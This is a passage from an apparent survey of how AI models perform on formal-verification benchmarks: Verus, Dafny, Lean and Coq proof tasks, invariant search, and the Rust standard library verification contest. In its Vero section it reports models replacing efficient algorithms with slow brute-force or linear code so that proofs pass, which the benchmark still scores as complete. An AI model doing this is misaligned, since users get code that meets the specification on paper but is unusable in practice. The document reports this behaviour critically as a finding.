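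- In 42 tasks, the code performs an atomic operation, one that other threads cannot interrupt, and the agent has to restore the ghost updates that go with it. In one task, a function reads a value that some thread has already initialised, and the missing ghost code has to recover the permission to read it.
- In 33 tasks, the agent has to prove that a transition of a state machine preserves the invariants. In an example with a reader-writer lock, the agent proves that there are no active or waiting readers at the start.

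Agents may not change the code or the specifications, and they have 20 minutes per task. Another 17 tasks each remove all the selected proofs from a module.

The researchers tested four coding agents (Codex, OpenCode, GitHub Copilot and Pi), all with GPT-5.6 Luna at medium reasoning effort. Each agent solved 56 to 64 of the focused tasks (75–85%) and 5 to 8 of the full modules (29–47%). Seven focused tasks, all involving atomic operations, remained unsolved by any agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in OpenCode and Pi, then solved five of those seven tasks, but only one of the seven full modules that no agent had solved.

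*VerusWeave* interprets the lower scores on full modules as a sign that coordinating several repairs is harder than making them one at a time. But the number of tasks in a module explains most of the drop. A full module combines about four focused tasks on average, and an agent that solves each one with 80% probability, independently of the others, would finish all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The agent also has to complete all the proofs in the module within the same 20-minute limit.

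Success fell as the missing proof got longer and as the number of atomic operations rose. The agents had trouble keeping arithmetic within bounds and applying existing lemmas, and some responded unproductively to Verus's errors. Spending more tokens or money was not associated with solving more tasks.

The source projects are public, so the models may have seen the original proofs in training. As with CortenMM, the state-machine tasks supply the invariants. Each of these 33 tasks was solved by at least one agent, so proving that a supplied invariant is preserved no longer looks like the main obstacle, even in concurrent code.

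### Tools that search for invariants without a language model

Researchers built tools to search for invariants automatically well before language models could help. These tools generally work on a compact mathematical model of a protocol's design, so the code that implements the protocol needs a separate proof.

I4 (2019) runs a model checker on a small instance of a protocol, such as one with three machines, and generalises the invariant it finds to any number of machines. DistAI (2021) simulates the protocol and lists candidate statements that held throughout the simulations. It then weakens them until an SMT solver confirms they are inductive. It handles only statements of the form "for all machines, ...". DuoAI (2022), by largely the same group, also handles statements that there is some machine with a given property, which protocols based on majority votes often need.

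Most such tools require the protocol to be written in a restricted logic, because in richer languages no algorithm can always decide even whether a given invariant is inductive. *Paxos Made EPR* (2017) uses a similar restriction to make checking reliable, and requires the user to supply the invariant. The restricted logic has no arithmetic, so it cannot express a sum such as f + h + g + r. The lock server's invariant therefore has to be split into nine statements. Three rule out two holders, two grants or two releases, and six rule out the lock being in two different kinds of place at once.

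Basilisk (2025) avoids this restriction and works with Dafny. It relies on "provenance invariants", which connect a value to the step that produced it. In the lock server, for example, a client can hold the lock only if it received a grant. A tool can derive such invariants from the protocol's steps because only certain steps can set a given variable.

*Interactive Safety Verification of Distributed Protocols by Inductive Proof Decomposition* (2024) describes a tool that helps people organise the work of developing invariants by hand. The tool displays the proof as a graph of lemmas and reduces each counterexample to the relevant variables. Its developers found that this helped significantly, even on small protocols such as two-phase commit.

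### Models that propose one clause at a time

Cao and colleagues combine a language model with IC3, an older algorithm for building invariants piece by piece. Their system, IC3Syn, works on protocols written in TLA+, a language that engineers use to describe the designs of distributed systems. It proceeds in much the same way as the repairs to the lock server's invariant:

1. A model checker looks for a state that satisfies the current clauses but from which one step breaks the safety property.
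2. It traces that state backwards. If the trail leads to a starting state, the protocol really is unsafe.
3. Otherwise the language model proposes 10 to 15 clauses that would exclude the bad state, preferably together with others like it.
4. A second model checker discards clauses that are false in some reachable state. The system keeps a clause only if it also passes an induction check against the clauses already in place.
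5. The process repeats until the clauses support one another and no bad state is left.

If the model suggests nothing useful, IC3Syn can exclude the known bad states explicitly. Opus 4.6 had failed 44 times on two-phase commit on its own, but IC3Syn finished in under three minutes with two calls to the same model.

The team compared IC3Syn with earlier tools on 29 protocols. Most runs had a ten-minute limit, but the two hardest protocols had two hours.

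| Method | Source of candidate clauses | Protocols solved |
|---|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | Language model, one bad state or a few at a time | 29 of 29 |
| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash | The same, with a weaker model | 27 of 29 |
| IC3PO | IC3, exploiting symmetry between machines | 26 of 29 |
| Endive | Building blocks that an expert selects | 24 of 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Language model, whole invariant at once | 23 of 29 |
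| SWISS | Exhaustive search within templates | 17 of 29 |
| DistAI | Simulation | 13 of 29 |

DistAI's score may understate what it can do, because 15 of its runs ended in errors. The older tools are also often much faster, so there is little reason to use a language model for a simple protocol. On one lock server in the set, IC3PO found an invariant, also with nine clauses, in 2 seconds, while IC3Syn took 90 seconds and Opus 4.6 alone took 106.

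IC3Syn's advantage is in the hard cases. Only IC3Syn solved a protocol that MongoDB's replication system uses to elect a leader while the set of machines changes. It took 75 minutes and produced 15 clauses besides the safety property, though seven of them were enough. One of the hardest clauses applies to any two servers, s and t. Every group of machines that could form a majority for s must contain a machine that has either caught up with t's election term or moved to a newer configuration than s. Without this clause, an outdated majority could elect a second leader.

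IC3Syn checks its invariants only on small instances. The team then used a separate proof tool to prove that the invariants for all 29 protocols hold for any number of machines. Agents wrote most of these proofs, including one of more than 3,000 lines.

### Protocol proofs in Verus

The TLA+ results concern designs written in a different language from the systems code in VeruSAGE-Bench. Strelbytska and colleagues bring the two closer by translating TLA+ specifications, collected from 838 public repositories, into Verus using definitions from Anvil's temporal-logic library. From these they chose 40 properties to test models on: ten general safety properties, ten stating that variables keep the right type, ten other invariants and ten liveness properties. The model receives the translated protocol and the theorem and must write the whole proof. If the property is not inductive, the model must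 strengthen it without help.

Each of 11 models had three tries per task and could run Verus up to ten times in each try. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro solved all 40 tasks. Opus 5 succeeded on every try, usually with only one run of Verus. Liveness was the hardest category. Counting a model's three tries at a task as one attempt, the models succeeded in 58 of 110 attempts at liveness tasks, compared with 73 to 76 in the other categories.

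In late 2025, Yang and colleagues wrote that Sonnet 4.5 could not infer inductive invariants. The newer results suggest that models have become much better at this, but do not show by how much. The 40 tasks come from properties that agents running Claude Opus had already proved, which excludes anything that was too hard for them. The paper does not report how many of the properties needed strengthening, and many statements about types need little or none. The protocols are also much smaller than the Anvil controllers, for which there appear to be no published scores from models as recent as Opus 5.

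Public specifications also contain mistakes, which can make an invariant easy to find for the wrong reason. In one leader-election protocol, the property to prove was that no two machines are ever leaders in the same term. The agent first argued that this was false and gave a ten-step counterexample, but a second agent reviewing its work found that the first step was impossible. The first agent then proved the property using the invariant that any leader or candidate is the only machine in its cluster. This invariant held because an error in how the specification handled messages prevented any machine in a larger cluster from standing for election.

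## Finding lemmas and completing a whole repository

A long proof needs many facts that nobody has written down yet, such as inductive invariants. Whoever writes the proof has to decide which of these facts to prove separately as lemmas, how general to make them, and in what order to prove them. Verification researchers call this decomposition. In most of the tests described so far, people had already done it, and the model only had to fill in the proofs.

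### Why a lemma may have to be more general than its use

Suppose a specification defines the sum of a list as the first item plus the sum of the rest. The program instead keeps a running total t, as a loop would:

Sum([]) = 0 and Sum([x] + s) = x + Sum(s)

Run([], t) = t and Run([x] + s, t) = Run(s, t + x)

The program starts with a total of 0, so the fact to prove is Run(s, 0) = Sum(s). Direct induction on s fails. It assumes the fact for s and tries to prove it for [x] + s. By definition, Run([x] + s, 0) equals Run(s, x), but the assumption covers only Run(s, 0), so the proof works only if x is 0.

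A more general lemma works:

Run(s, t) = t + Sum(s), for every t

Now Run([x] + s, t) equals Run(s, t + x). The assumption holds for any total, including t + x, so Run(s, t + x) equals t + x + Sum(s), which is t + Sum([x] + s). Setting t to 0 gives the original fact.

Strengthening an invariant helps for the same reason. A model can try many times to prove a statement that induction cannot prove as it stands, and the verifier doesn't suggest a more general one.

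The order in which lemmas are proved also matters, because one may depend on another. The last step above regroups a sum, which the solver can do for integers without help. If the program combined items with a custom operation, such as merging two logs, the programmer would first need a lemma showing that the grouping doesn't change the result. That lemma might in turn need others about how a log stores its entries.

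### VeruSAGE-Bench without its helper lemmas

The no-lemma tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench test whether a model can break a proof into lemmas, one function at a time. Yang and colleagues took the 460 functions whose human-written proofs use helper lemmas and deleted those lemmas, except any that state axioms, which no model could have proved.

With the lemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 71% of the 460 functions, and Claude Opus 4.5 proved 92%. Without them, the rates fell to 57% and 87%. The table gives the results without lemmas, all obtained with the general coding agent.

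| Project | No-lemma tasks | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5, cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil, temporal-logic library | 83 | 95% | 100% | $1.50 |
| Node replication | 5 | 100% | 100% | $7.30 |
| Vest | 4 | 100% | 100% | $3.60 |
| Memory allocator | 47 | 72% | 100% | $24.40 |
| IronKV | 30 | 50% | 97% | $21.50 |
| Atmosphere | 71 | 58% | 96% | $59.20 |
| Storage | 29 | 55% | 93% | $28.00 |
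| NRKernel | 133 | 44% | 84% | $85.20 |
| Anvil, controllers | 58 | 19% | 41% | $96.30 |
| All | 460 | 57% | 87% | $52.00 |

Almost all of Opus 4.5's drop comes from the Anvil controllers. With the human lemmas, it failed 11 of the 63 controller tasks, so it must have proved at least 47 of the 58 in the table. Without them, it proved 24 of those 58, which is at least 23 fewer. The drop from 92% to 87% over all 460 tasks is about 24 proofs. In the other projects taken together, it proved about as many functions without the human lemmas as with them.

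These proofs took more work, however, with Opus 4.5 averaging 31 minutes and $52 per no-lemma task. Yang and colleagues describe this as about four times the normal cost, but their normal figure of $13.65 is an average over all 849 tasks. Adjusting it for the mix of projects among the 460 gives about $15, so $52 is closer to three and a half times the normal cost.

The experiment removes only part of the human work of breaking down the problem, because people had still chosen the functions and written their contracts. Each lemma also needed to support only one proof, so a model could state it as narrowly as that proof allowed.

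Yang and colleagues released a harder subset of 95 tasks for testing future models. It combines the 58 no-lemma controller tasks with the 37 normal tasks that no configuration had solved. The best score on it is 25%, which comes entirely from Opus 4.5's 24 controller proofs. The score is a baseline for newer models and adds no new evidence about Opus 4.5.

In the Atmosphere comparison, Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of 17 proofs from the developers' partial versions but only 6 from scratch. Those 6 took an average of 7.3 minutes from scratch, compared with 4.7 minutes from the partial proofs. These differences overstate how much the choice of intermediate facts matters by itself, because the partial proofs had only one or two gaps each, so the developers had supplied much of the detailed argument as well as its structure.

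### Lemma statements in Lean projects

Much of the other evidence comes from Lean and Coq, where users write proofs that the prover checks step by step. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects, including verified compilers, type systems and cryptographic circuits. Each task is to prove one theorem, with the project's definitions available.

The tested models dated from around the start of 2026 and had eight attempts with up to three repairs each, but they could not explore the project as a coding agent would. Gemini 3 Pro did best, proving 41.0% of the theorems when the prompt contained only the definitions and lemmas that the human proof depends on, and 34.8% when it contained as much of the whole project as would fit. Of the features measured, the length of the longest chain of dependencies behind a theorem correlated most strongly with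 failure.

On a subset of 100 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro proved 65% when it was given the statements of the lemmas that come before the theorem in the same file, and 41% when it wasn't. The proofs of the lemmas were missing in both cases, so the difference came from knowing what the human authors had chosen to prove first.

Newer models can prove almost all of the theorems in the subset. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, reports that Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, running in ordinary coding agents, proved between 93 and 100 of the 100 theorems. The choice of agent still mattered. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 93 theorems in Codex but only 67 in OpenCode. Lwin did not test the full set of 500, where the helpful statements are missing.

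Models can also build the missing library. *VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns finished Lean proofs into reusable lemmas. One example is a program that sorts numbers by their last digit. Its proof includes the fact that inserting a number into the list neither loses nor duplicates anything. The system first moves this fact into a separate lemma. It then replaces "last digit" with an arbitrary sorting key and checks that the original proof still works. Finally, it compares the new lemma with those already in the library and merges any that overlap.

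The team removed the human-written supporting theorems from VeriSoftBench and tested three models with and without the automatically built library. The library raised the average success rate from 56.3% to 77.0%. One of the models, GLM 5.2, did nearly as well with the library (81%) as with the human-written theorems (84%). Models can therefore produce useful general lemmas when a system makes this a separate task, but an agent trying to finish one proof has less reason to write them.

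### How Vero tests whole repositories

*Vero*, released in August 2026, requires an agent to finish an entire project. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) built it by translating code from 43 real repositories into Lean 4. Thirteen were verification projects in Dafny, Verus or Coq. The other 30 were Python projects without formal specifications, so the team wrote specifications based on the documentation and tests. Language models did much of the translation, and people reviewed every stage.

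A small example in the paper is a bank with functions to create an account, check whether an account exists, and read its balance. One specification is that if an account does not yet exist, creating it gives it a balance of 0. The agent receives the data types, the function signatures and the specifications. It writes both the functions and the proofs in one mode, and only the proofs in the other, where the functions are already provided. In both modes, the agent has to work out what helper lemmas it needs.

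The 43 repositories contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. A repository counts as complete only if the agent proves every specification, and each run has a 90-minute limit. Agents can use Lean freely but cannot change the specifications, and the grader rejects proofs that rely on new axioms.

| Model and agent | Completed, writing code and proofs | Completed, code supplied | Specifications proved, writing code and proofs | Specifications proved, code supplied |
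|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, extra-high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 | 87% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, medium effort | 2 | 6 | 65% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 8 | 10 | 60% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 2 | 2 | 47% | 46% |

GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort completed 33 different repositories across the two modes. No other configuration completed any of the remaining ten.

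The time limit probably lowered the Claude scores. When writing both code and proofs, Opus 4.8 had a median of 195 lines of proof after 30 minutes and 811 when time ran out, and it was still adding more. About 78% of the specifications that the two Claude models left unproved had no proof at all. GPT-5.5 worked much faster, completing 25 of its 27 repositories in the first 45 minutes, so a longer limit might have helped it less.

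### Why the failures cluster

When GPT-5.5 wrote both code and proofs, it proved 87.3% of the specifications and completed 63% of the repositories. These two figures are hard to reconcile if failures occur at random. An average repository has about 63 specifications. If each one independently had an 87.3% chance of success, the chance of proving all of them would be

0.873⁶³ ≈ 0.0002

or about one in 5,000. Repositories vary in size, from 9 specifications to 203, and small ones are easier to complete by luck. But even with the actual sizes, independent failures would lead one to expect fewer than one completed repository out of 43. GPT-5.5 completed 27, so its failures must be concentrated in a few places.

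The results for individual repositories confirm this. Of GPT-5.5's 343 failures in this mode, 327 are in the ten repositories that no agent completed. The model proved 54% of the specifications in those ten and 99.2% in the other 33. Grouping the repositories by their results exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but most of the benchmark was nearly solved and a minority of repositories remained very hard.

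Ye and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to a few missing invariants that many specifications share. The clearest case is a piggy-bank smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. All four configurations proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications in both modes. Each of those 17 concerns a single call; one states that only the owner can break open the piggy bank. The other six concern every state the blockchain can reach, or a whole sequence of steps. One states that the balance recorded in the contract equals the money in its account, as long as no payments are waiting to go out. Proving this requires an inductive invariant, which none of the agents found.

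Verdict is a Verus project that checks security certificates. Every configuration failed the same seven of its 119 specifications, so none proved more than 112. Four of the seven concern wildcards in certificate names, and three concern reading fields from a certificate. Each group seems to share one difficulty, although the paper does not identify a missing invariant behind either.

Shared invariants cannot explain all the clustering. About a third of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unproved failed because the project did not build. In two repositories, it proved no specifications when it wrote the code itself, but proved 36 of 46 and 27 of 48 when it was given the code. Another 14% of its unproved specifications had proofs that the grader rejected. Many of these proofs used a Lean command that checks a finite list of cases by running compiled code. The results were often true, but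 the grader accepts only proofs checked by Lean's small trusted core. Up to half of the unproved specifications may therefore have failed because of broken builds or rejected proofs rather than a missing idea, though a broken build can also hide unfinished proofs.

The all-or-nothing score also magnifies differences between strong agents. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from medium to extra-high increased the share of specifications proved from 65% to 87% and the number of completed repositories from 2 to 27. If an agent's failures were independent, it would need to prove about 98.9% of specifications to have an even chance of completing an average repository.

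### Shared lemmas and long chains

Across the 82 runs that completed a repository, from all configurations and both modes, helper lemmas that the agents invented typically made up more than 70% of the proof text. In 80 of these runs, at least two specifications used the same lemma, and in 65, at least five did.

The largest example is a deposit contract that originally came from a Dafny project. It stores deposits at the ends of a Merkle tree, in which each higher node holds a value computed from the two nodes below, so that the root summarises the whole tree. GPT-5.5 proved all 79 specifications with the help of 99 lemmas. The proofs run to 6,052 lines in four layers, and each layer depends only on those below it:

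- facts about lists of bits (846 lines)
- facts about the shape of complete trees (1,384 lines)
- the computation of the root (3,479 lines)
- the contract itself (343 lines)

These lemmas made many of the specifications easy to prove. One specification is that two complete trees of the same height with the same deposits have the same root. Its proof is a two-line call to a 94-line lemma.

Another specification requires that adding a batch of deposits has the same result as adding them one at a time. As with the running total, induction on this statement alone fails, because the next step also depends on the contract still being in a valid state with its settings unchanged. GPT-5.5 therefore proved a stronger statement with five parts. After any batch, the state is valid, the list of deposits is the old list followed by the new ones, and three settings (the tree's height, its method of combining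 nodes and its default value) are unchanged. The proof can then assume all five parts at the next step.

In an earlier round of testing, GPT-5.5 failed seven of the 79 specifications, all because it lacked a single lemma about how the tree changes when someone adds a deposit. The same configuration proved all seven in the final round, so the earlier failures did not show a firm limit on what the model could do.

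Specifications that needed long chains of lemmas were also harder for the other agents. Ye and colleagues counted the layers of lemmas beneath each proof in repositories that GPT-5.5 had completed with the code supplied. They then checked whether the other seven combinations of model and mode had proved the same specifications.

| Layers of helper lemmas in GPT-5.5's proof | Proved by others, writing code and proofs | Proved by others, code supplied |
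|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 80% |
| Four or more | 51% | 39% |

The number of layers is an imperfect measure of difficulty because a different proof might need fewer. The evidence from shared lemmas is also limited, since the 82 completed runs all come from projects with many related specifications and the paper gives no matching figures for unfinished runs. The paper shows that successful agents build shared lemmas, but not that unfinished runs usually failed because they lacked them.

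Failure rates also varied by type of specification, and the highest, 47%, was for specifications stating that an output accounts for all relevant inputs. Specifications that use a supplied helper definition failed 15 percentage points more often than others in the same repository, and those that call a function repeatedly failed 12 points more often.

### Settling on the code too early

An agent that writes its own code can make the proof easier by choosing a simpler algorithm. One of the Python repositories assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The supplied Lean version uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but needs 409 lines and complicated bookkeeping. Every configuration proved 12 of its 19 specifications but failed to prove the other seven, which are about finding the best assignment.

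When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (at both effort levels) could write the code themselves, they replaced it with a search through every possible assignment. This search closely matches the specification's definition of the best assignment, and the models proved all 19 specifications in all three runs. But the new program is too slow to use on large inputs, since 20 workers and 20 jobs allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments. The benchmark still counts the repository as complete because the specifications set no limit on running time.

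In a library of sorted lists, GPT-5.5 similarly replaced the original code with a version that was easier to verify. The original code looks up values by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range that could contain the value. A proof needs an invariant that relates this shrinking range to the order of the list. GPT-5.5 proved 24 of 49 specifications for the original code. It proved all 49 after writing a version that goes through the list one item at a time, because ordinary induction on the list was then enough.

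Agents rarely simplified their code later in a run. In every configuration, the typical amount of code had stopped growing by the halfway point, while the proofs kept getting longer. In a library for polynomial arithmetic, Opus 4.8 wrote its own function for removing leading zeros and then needed to prove that it matched the one in the specification. Attempts at this lemma appear in 16 of the 76 scratch files it left. It changed the proof each time without changing the function. Ye and colleagues point out that it could have made the lemma trivial by copying the specification's definition. The run ended with 17 of 48 specifications proved.

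Having to write the code can also make a repository harder for an agent to complete. Of the 172 pairings of a repository with a model configuration, 17 succeeded only when the code was supplied and 13 only when the agent wrote it. Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 specifications in a data-compression project when the code was supplied. When it had to write the code, it left three functions empty, the project did not build, and the model scored zero.

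### Aria and a complete library in Coq

One result seems to contradict the claim that models struggle to complete large projects. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, July 2026) reports that the system Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory. Experts can spend hours or days on one of the library's harder proofs.

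Aria uses Claude Opus 4.7 in an ordinary coding agent. It gives the agent one lemma at a time, with no instructions on how to prove it. If Coq rejects the proof, Aria returns the line that failed, the error message and what remained to be proved at that point. The agent can retry up to 30 times. It proved 79% of the lemmas on the first attempt, and none needed more than 28 retries. The run used about 380 hours of model time and no human help.

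Aria also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries from RustBelt, a project based on Iris, and all 318 lemmas in a library about regular languages. Earlier systems had proved only about one in eight of the lemmas about regular languages.

Kan and colleagues removed the proofs but kept the definitions and left every lemma statement, about 38 per file, in its original place. Aria therefore never had to decide which facts the library should contain, how general they should be, or in what order to prove them. The Iris developers had already made those choices and refined them over more than a decade. In the logs, the agent often looked for a similar lemma nearby and adapted its proof.

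The model still had to organise the argument within each proof, sometimes over more than 200 lines. Aria is therefore strong evidence that a 2026 model can reliably prove the lemmas in a good human decomposition, even in very difficult material. With no failures in 4,257 lemmas, the failure rate on this kind of task is probably below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, an agent would complete an average Vero repository about 94% of the time.

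Opus 4.8, from the same model family, completed only 10 of Vero's 43 repositories when the code was supplied. The missing lemmas and the time limit are both likely reasons. Aria spent an average of 321 seconds on each lemma and up to 4.7 hours on the hardest one in Iris. Vero's limit of 90 minutes for 63 specifications allows less than 90 seconds for each. Nobody has tested the same model on the same project with and without the human lemma statements under a long time limit, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes.

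A smaller experiment with Aria suggests that splitting proofs into smaller lemmas may help. Volunteers are translating Iris into Lean, and Aria proved all 72 lemmas in three files that nobody had translated yet. The Coq versions of these files cover the same mathematics in 49 larger lemmas. Aria's first attempt succeeded for 75.5% of the Coq lemmas and 90.3% of the Lean ones. The average time per lemma was 149 seconds in Coq and 97 in Lean, but Lean had more lemmas, so the total was about two hours in both cases. The switch from Coq to Lean may also explain part of the improvement.

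Iris has been public for years, so the model may have been trained on the original proofs. Kan and colleagues report that Aria's proofs differ from the published ones, apart from trivial one-line cases. The Lean lemmas are a somewhat better check because no Lean proofs of them existed, although Coq proofs did.

### What carries over to Verus and Dafny

The need for a general enough lemma or a strong enough invariant comes from the mathematics, so it is the same in every prover. For example, the deposit contract needs its five-part statement in Dafny as much as in Lean. Vero offers some direct evidence, because nine of its repositories were originally in Dafny or Verus. GPT-5.5 completed seven of them in at least one mode, including parts of IronKV and Vest, which also appear in VeruSAGE-Bench. It did not complete Verdict or a library for Unicode text. It completed only one of the four repositories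 that came from Coq.

Lean scores do not carry over to Verus and Dafny. An SMT solver can prove many small steps automatically that a Lean user may have to write out, which should make some proofs shorter in Verus and Dafny. But Lean shows the remaining goal after each step, which can suggest the missing lemma. Yang and colleagues note that Verus's standard library has hundreds of lemmas, compared with hundreds of thousands in Lean's main mathematical library.

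Vero also leaves out most of the code on which Opus 4.5 did worst in Verus. Its designers found that concurrent systems and properties about behaviour over time did not translate well into a Lean project of moderate size. The Anvil controllers, where Opus 4.5 completed half as many proofs without the human lemmas, belong to this group. A high score on Vero would therefore not guarantee similar results on a verified distributed system.

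The newest models may do much better than those in Vero. In October and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released AI-written proofs, checked in Lean, that settled major open problems in complexity theory, so current models are unlikely to fail for lack of raw proof ability. Lwin used GPT-6 Astra to write 233 Lean files, about 28,600 lines in total, that prove six connected theorems about a programming language's type system. A person still had to restart the work after technical failures and give strategic guidance.

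## The Rust standard library effort

Most of the systems in VeruSAGE-Bench were written with verification in mind. The developers of the Rust standard library wrote it for speed and general use, and nearly every Rust program depends on it. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the Rust Foundation, which supports the language, began a public contest to verify the library. The contest shows what it takes to verify a large codebase that was not designed for proofs, although it isn't a benchmark of language models and a conventional program generated most of its proofs.

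*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest up to March 2026. The library has about 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks. About 7,500 functions are unsafe, meaning a caller who misuses them can corrupt memory. Another 3,000 are safe to call but contain unsafe code.

The organisers divided the work into challenges. Each one has a list of functions, the assumptions contestants may make, the criteria for success and usually a cash reward. For example, the contest's handbook, *Verify Rust Standard Library Effort*, lists 15 functions in the challenge on text strings, and for nine of them the proof must hold for text of any length. Every solution must run automatically, and two committee members must approve it.

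*Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort* (Le Blanc and Lam, 2025) reports that the committee had accepted solutions to 9 of 27 challenges by October 2025, with rewards between $5,000 and $25,000. There were 29 challenges by March 2026.

### Undefined behaviour and correctness

The Rust compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. Blocks marked `unsafe` allow a few extra operations that the compiler cannot check, such as reading from a raw pointer (a bare memory address). A mistake there can cause undefined behaviour, which means that the program may do anything, including crash, return nonsense or let an attacker take control. Typical causes are reading past the end of an array, using memory after releasing it, and data races, in which two threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one writes to it.

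Write ok(f, x) for "running f on the valid input x causes no undefined behaviour". For a safe function, the contest usually asks for a proof of

∀x: ok(f, x)

An unsafe function may rely on its callers to meet a precondition, so the proof is of

∀x: pre(x) → ok(f, x)

Functional correctness also requires the right result:

∀x: pre(x) → (ok(f, x) ∧ post(x, f(x)))

A version of the earlier `IndexOf` method that always returned -1 would have no undefined behaviour, because it would never read the array, but it would still break its contract whenever the array contained `x`.

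Le Blanc and Lam say the contest focuses on safety because Rust has a list of the possible sources of undefined behaviour, while people do not agree on what full correctness of the library would cover. A few challenges go beyond safety. The one on sorting short slices, for example, also requires a proof that the functions sort.

The weaker goal is also much easier to automate. Safe functions don't need individually written specifications, because the requirement is the same for every function. Unsafe functions still need preconditions, and the library mostly states these in English comments. One comment in the code for heaps, for instance, justifies an unsafe call on the grounds that the heap is never empty at that point. Somebody has to turn such comments into formal contracts before a tool can check them.

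### How Kani checks a function

Contestants have mostly used Kani, a tool from AWS. It checks a proof harness, a small test-like function that calls the code on all possible inputs. This harness, simplified from an example by Cook and colleagues, checks a function that shifts the bits of a number to the left:

```
#[kani::proof]
fn check_shift() {
    let number: u32 = kani::any();
    let places: u32 = kani::any();
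    let _ = number.wrapping_shl(places);
}
```

Each call to `kani::any()` stands for every possible 32-bit value, so the harness covers 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs. Like Verus and Dafny, Kani uses a solver to look for inputs that would cause an error, rather than trying each pair. The harness has no postcondition, so a function that shifted by the wrong number of places could pass.

Loops are harder for Kani, which normally copies the loop body a fixed number of times and checks that no input needs another pass. If the check succeeds, the proof covers every input that the harness allows. In *Kani*, Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. Its loop runs at most 93 times, but copying it produced a formula so large that Kani did not finish within an hour.

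The team then wrote a loop invariant stating that each pass preserves the common divisors of the two numbers. Kani could now check one arbitrary pass, much as Dafny does, and it finished in 0.54 seconds, but the only postcondition it proved was that the result is positive. The invariant also implies that the result divides both inputs, but Z3 could not derive this.

Kani also does not detect some kinds of undefined behaviour, including data races and violations of Rust's aliasing rules, which restrict when two references may point to the same data.

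### From handwritten harnesses to Autoharness

In the first sixteen months, contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand, 694 of them with contracts. They also wrote more than 50 proofs in VeriFast, a tool that requires more annotation. The number of new contracts levelled off around October 2025, when most of the library was still unverified. Around that time, Le Blanc and Lam found Kani contracts on 361 (4%) of the 9,078 functions in the library's core that are unsafe or contain unsafe code.

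The Kani team therefore built Autoharness, which writes harnesses automatically. It is a pass inside Kani's compiler and involves no language model. It works through the library as follows:

1. It lists every function and skips those it cannot handle, such as functions that work on values of any type.
2. For each remaining function, it creates one variable per argument and lets that variable take every value its type allows.
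3. It adds a call to the function with those variables.
4. If the function has a contract, Kani assumes the precondition and checks the postcondition. Otherwise, Kani only checks for undefined behaviour.

Checking a function on every value its inputs' types allow sometimes covers too much. The library's `Duration` type stores seconds and nanoseconds separately, and the nanoseconds must stay below one billion, but the integer type that holds them permits larger values. A failure on one of those values is not a bug, because no well-behaved program would create such a duration. Developers can state the rule formally, and a contract can then use it as a precondition.

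Autoharness generated 16,748 harnesses, and 11,970 of them passed. Delmas and colleagues report that the full set runs on every code change and takes about 69 minutes.

### How much the proofs guarantee

The totals don't show the large difference between safe and unsafe functions. The numbers below come from Cook and colleagues' results, and the harness count for ordinary safe functions is calculated from them by subtraction.

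| Type of function | Harnesses generated | Passed | Passed with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4,645 | 806 (17%) | 184 |
| Safe, with unsafe code inside | 1,126 | 970 (86%) | 44 |
| Other safe functions | 10,977 | 10,194 (93%) | 67 |
| All | 16,748 | 11,970 (71%) | 295 |

About 85% of the successes are proofs about ordinary safe functions. These proofs are useful because Kani also follows the functions' calls into unsafe code. But if a function never reaches unsafe code, the compiler has already ruled out most undefined behaviour, so the proof adds less.

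Unsafe functions account for 80% of the failures, which is unsurprising because many such functions are safe only under a precondition that nobody has formalised. A failed harness may therefore indicate a missing contract rather than a bug in the code.

Another 622 unsafe functions passed without any precondition. Some may be harmless on every input, while others may be unsafe for reasons that Kani doesn't check, such as aliasing. Cook and colleagues treat these results as candidates for human review because the proof alone can't distinguish the two cases.

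The strongest group is the 989 harnesses that passed with a contract, of which 295 were automatic and 694 handwritten. That total equals about 3% of the number of functions in the library, but the harnesses may cover fewer distinct functions because contributors sometimes write a separate one for each type that a function accepts. Most of these contracts concern safety, so 989 is not the number of functions proved to return the right answer.

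The effort has found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities. Cook and colleagues attribute this to the library's existing testing, which includes Miri, a tool that detects undefined behaviour while a program runs. Contributors did find missing `unsafe` markers, incorrect safety comments and wrong results from some shift operations, and the Rust developers have fixed these.

### The VeriFast proof of LinkedList

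The proof of the library's `LinkedList` is an example of what people can achieve with more effort. A linked list stores each item in a separate node, with pointers to its neighbours. The challenge required a proof for lists of any length, while Kani can handle them only up to some fixed length. Bart Jacobs of KU Leuven, a VeriFast developer, solved it using VeriFast.

VeriFast uses separation logic, a way of reasoning about which part of a program owns which piece of memory. In a simplified form with pointers in only one direction, the definition of a list is:

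List(p, []) means that p is null

List(p, [p] + rest) means that p points to a node whose next pointer is q, ∗ List(q, rest)

The symbol ∗ means "and, in separate memory". It rules out a list that loops back on itself, because the same node would then have to be in two separate parts of memory. It also means changing the first node cannot affect the rest of the list.

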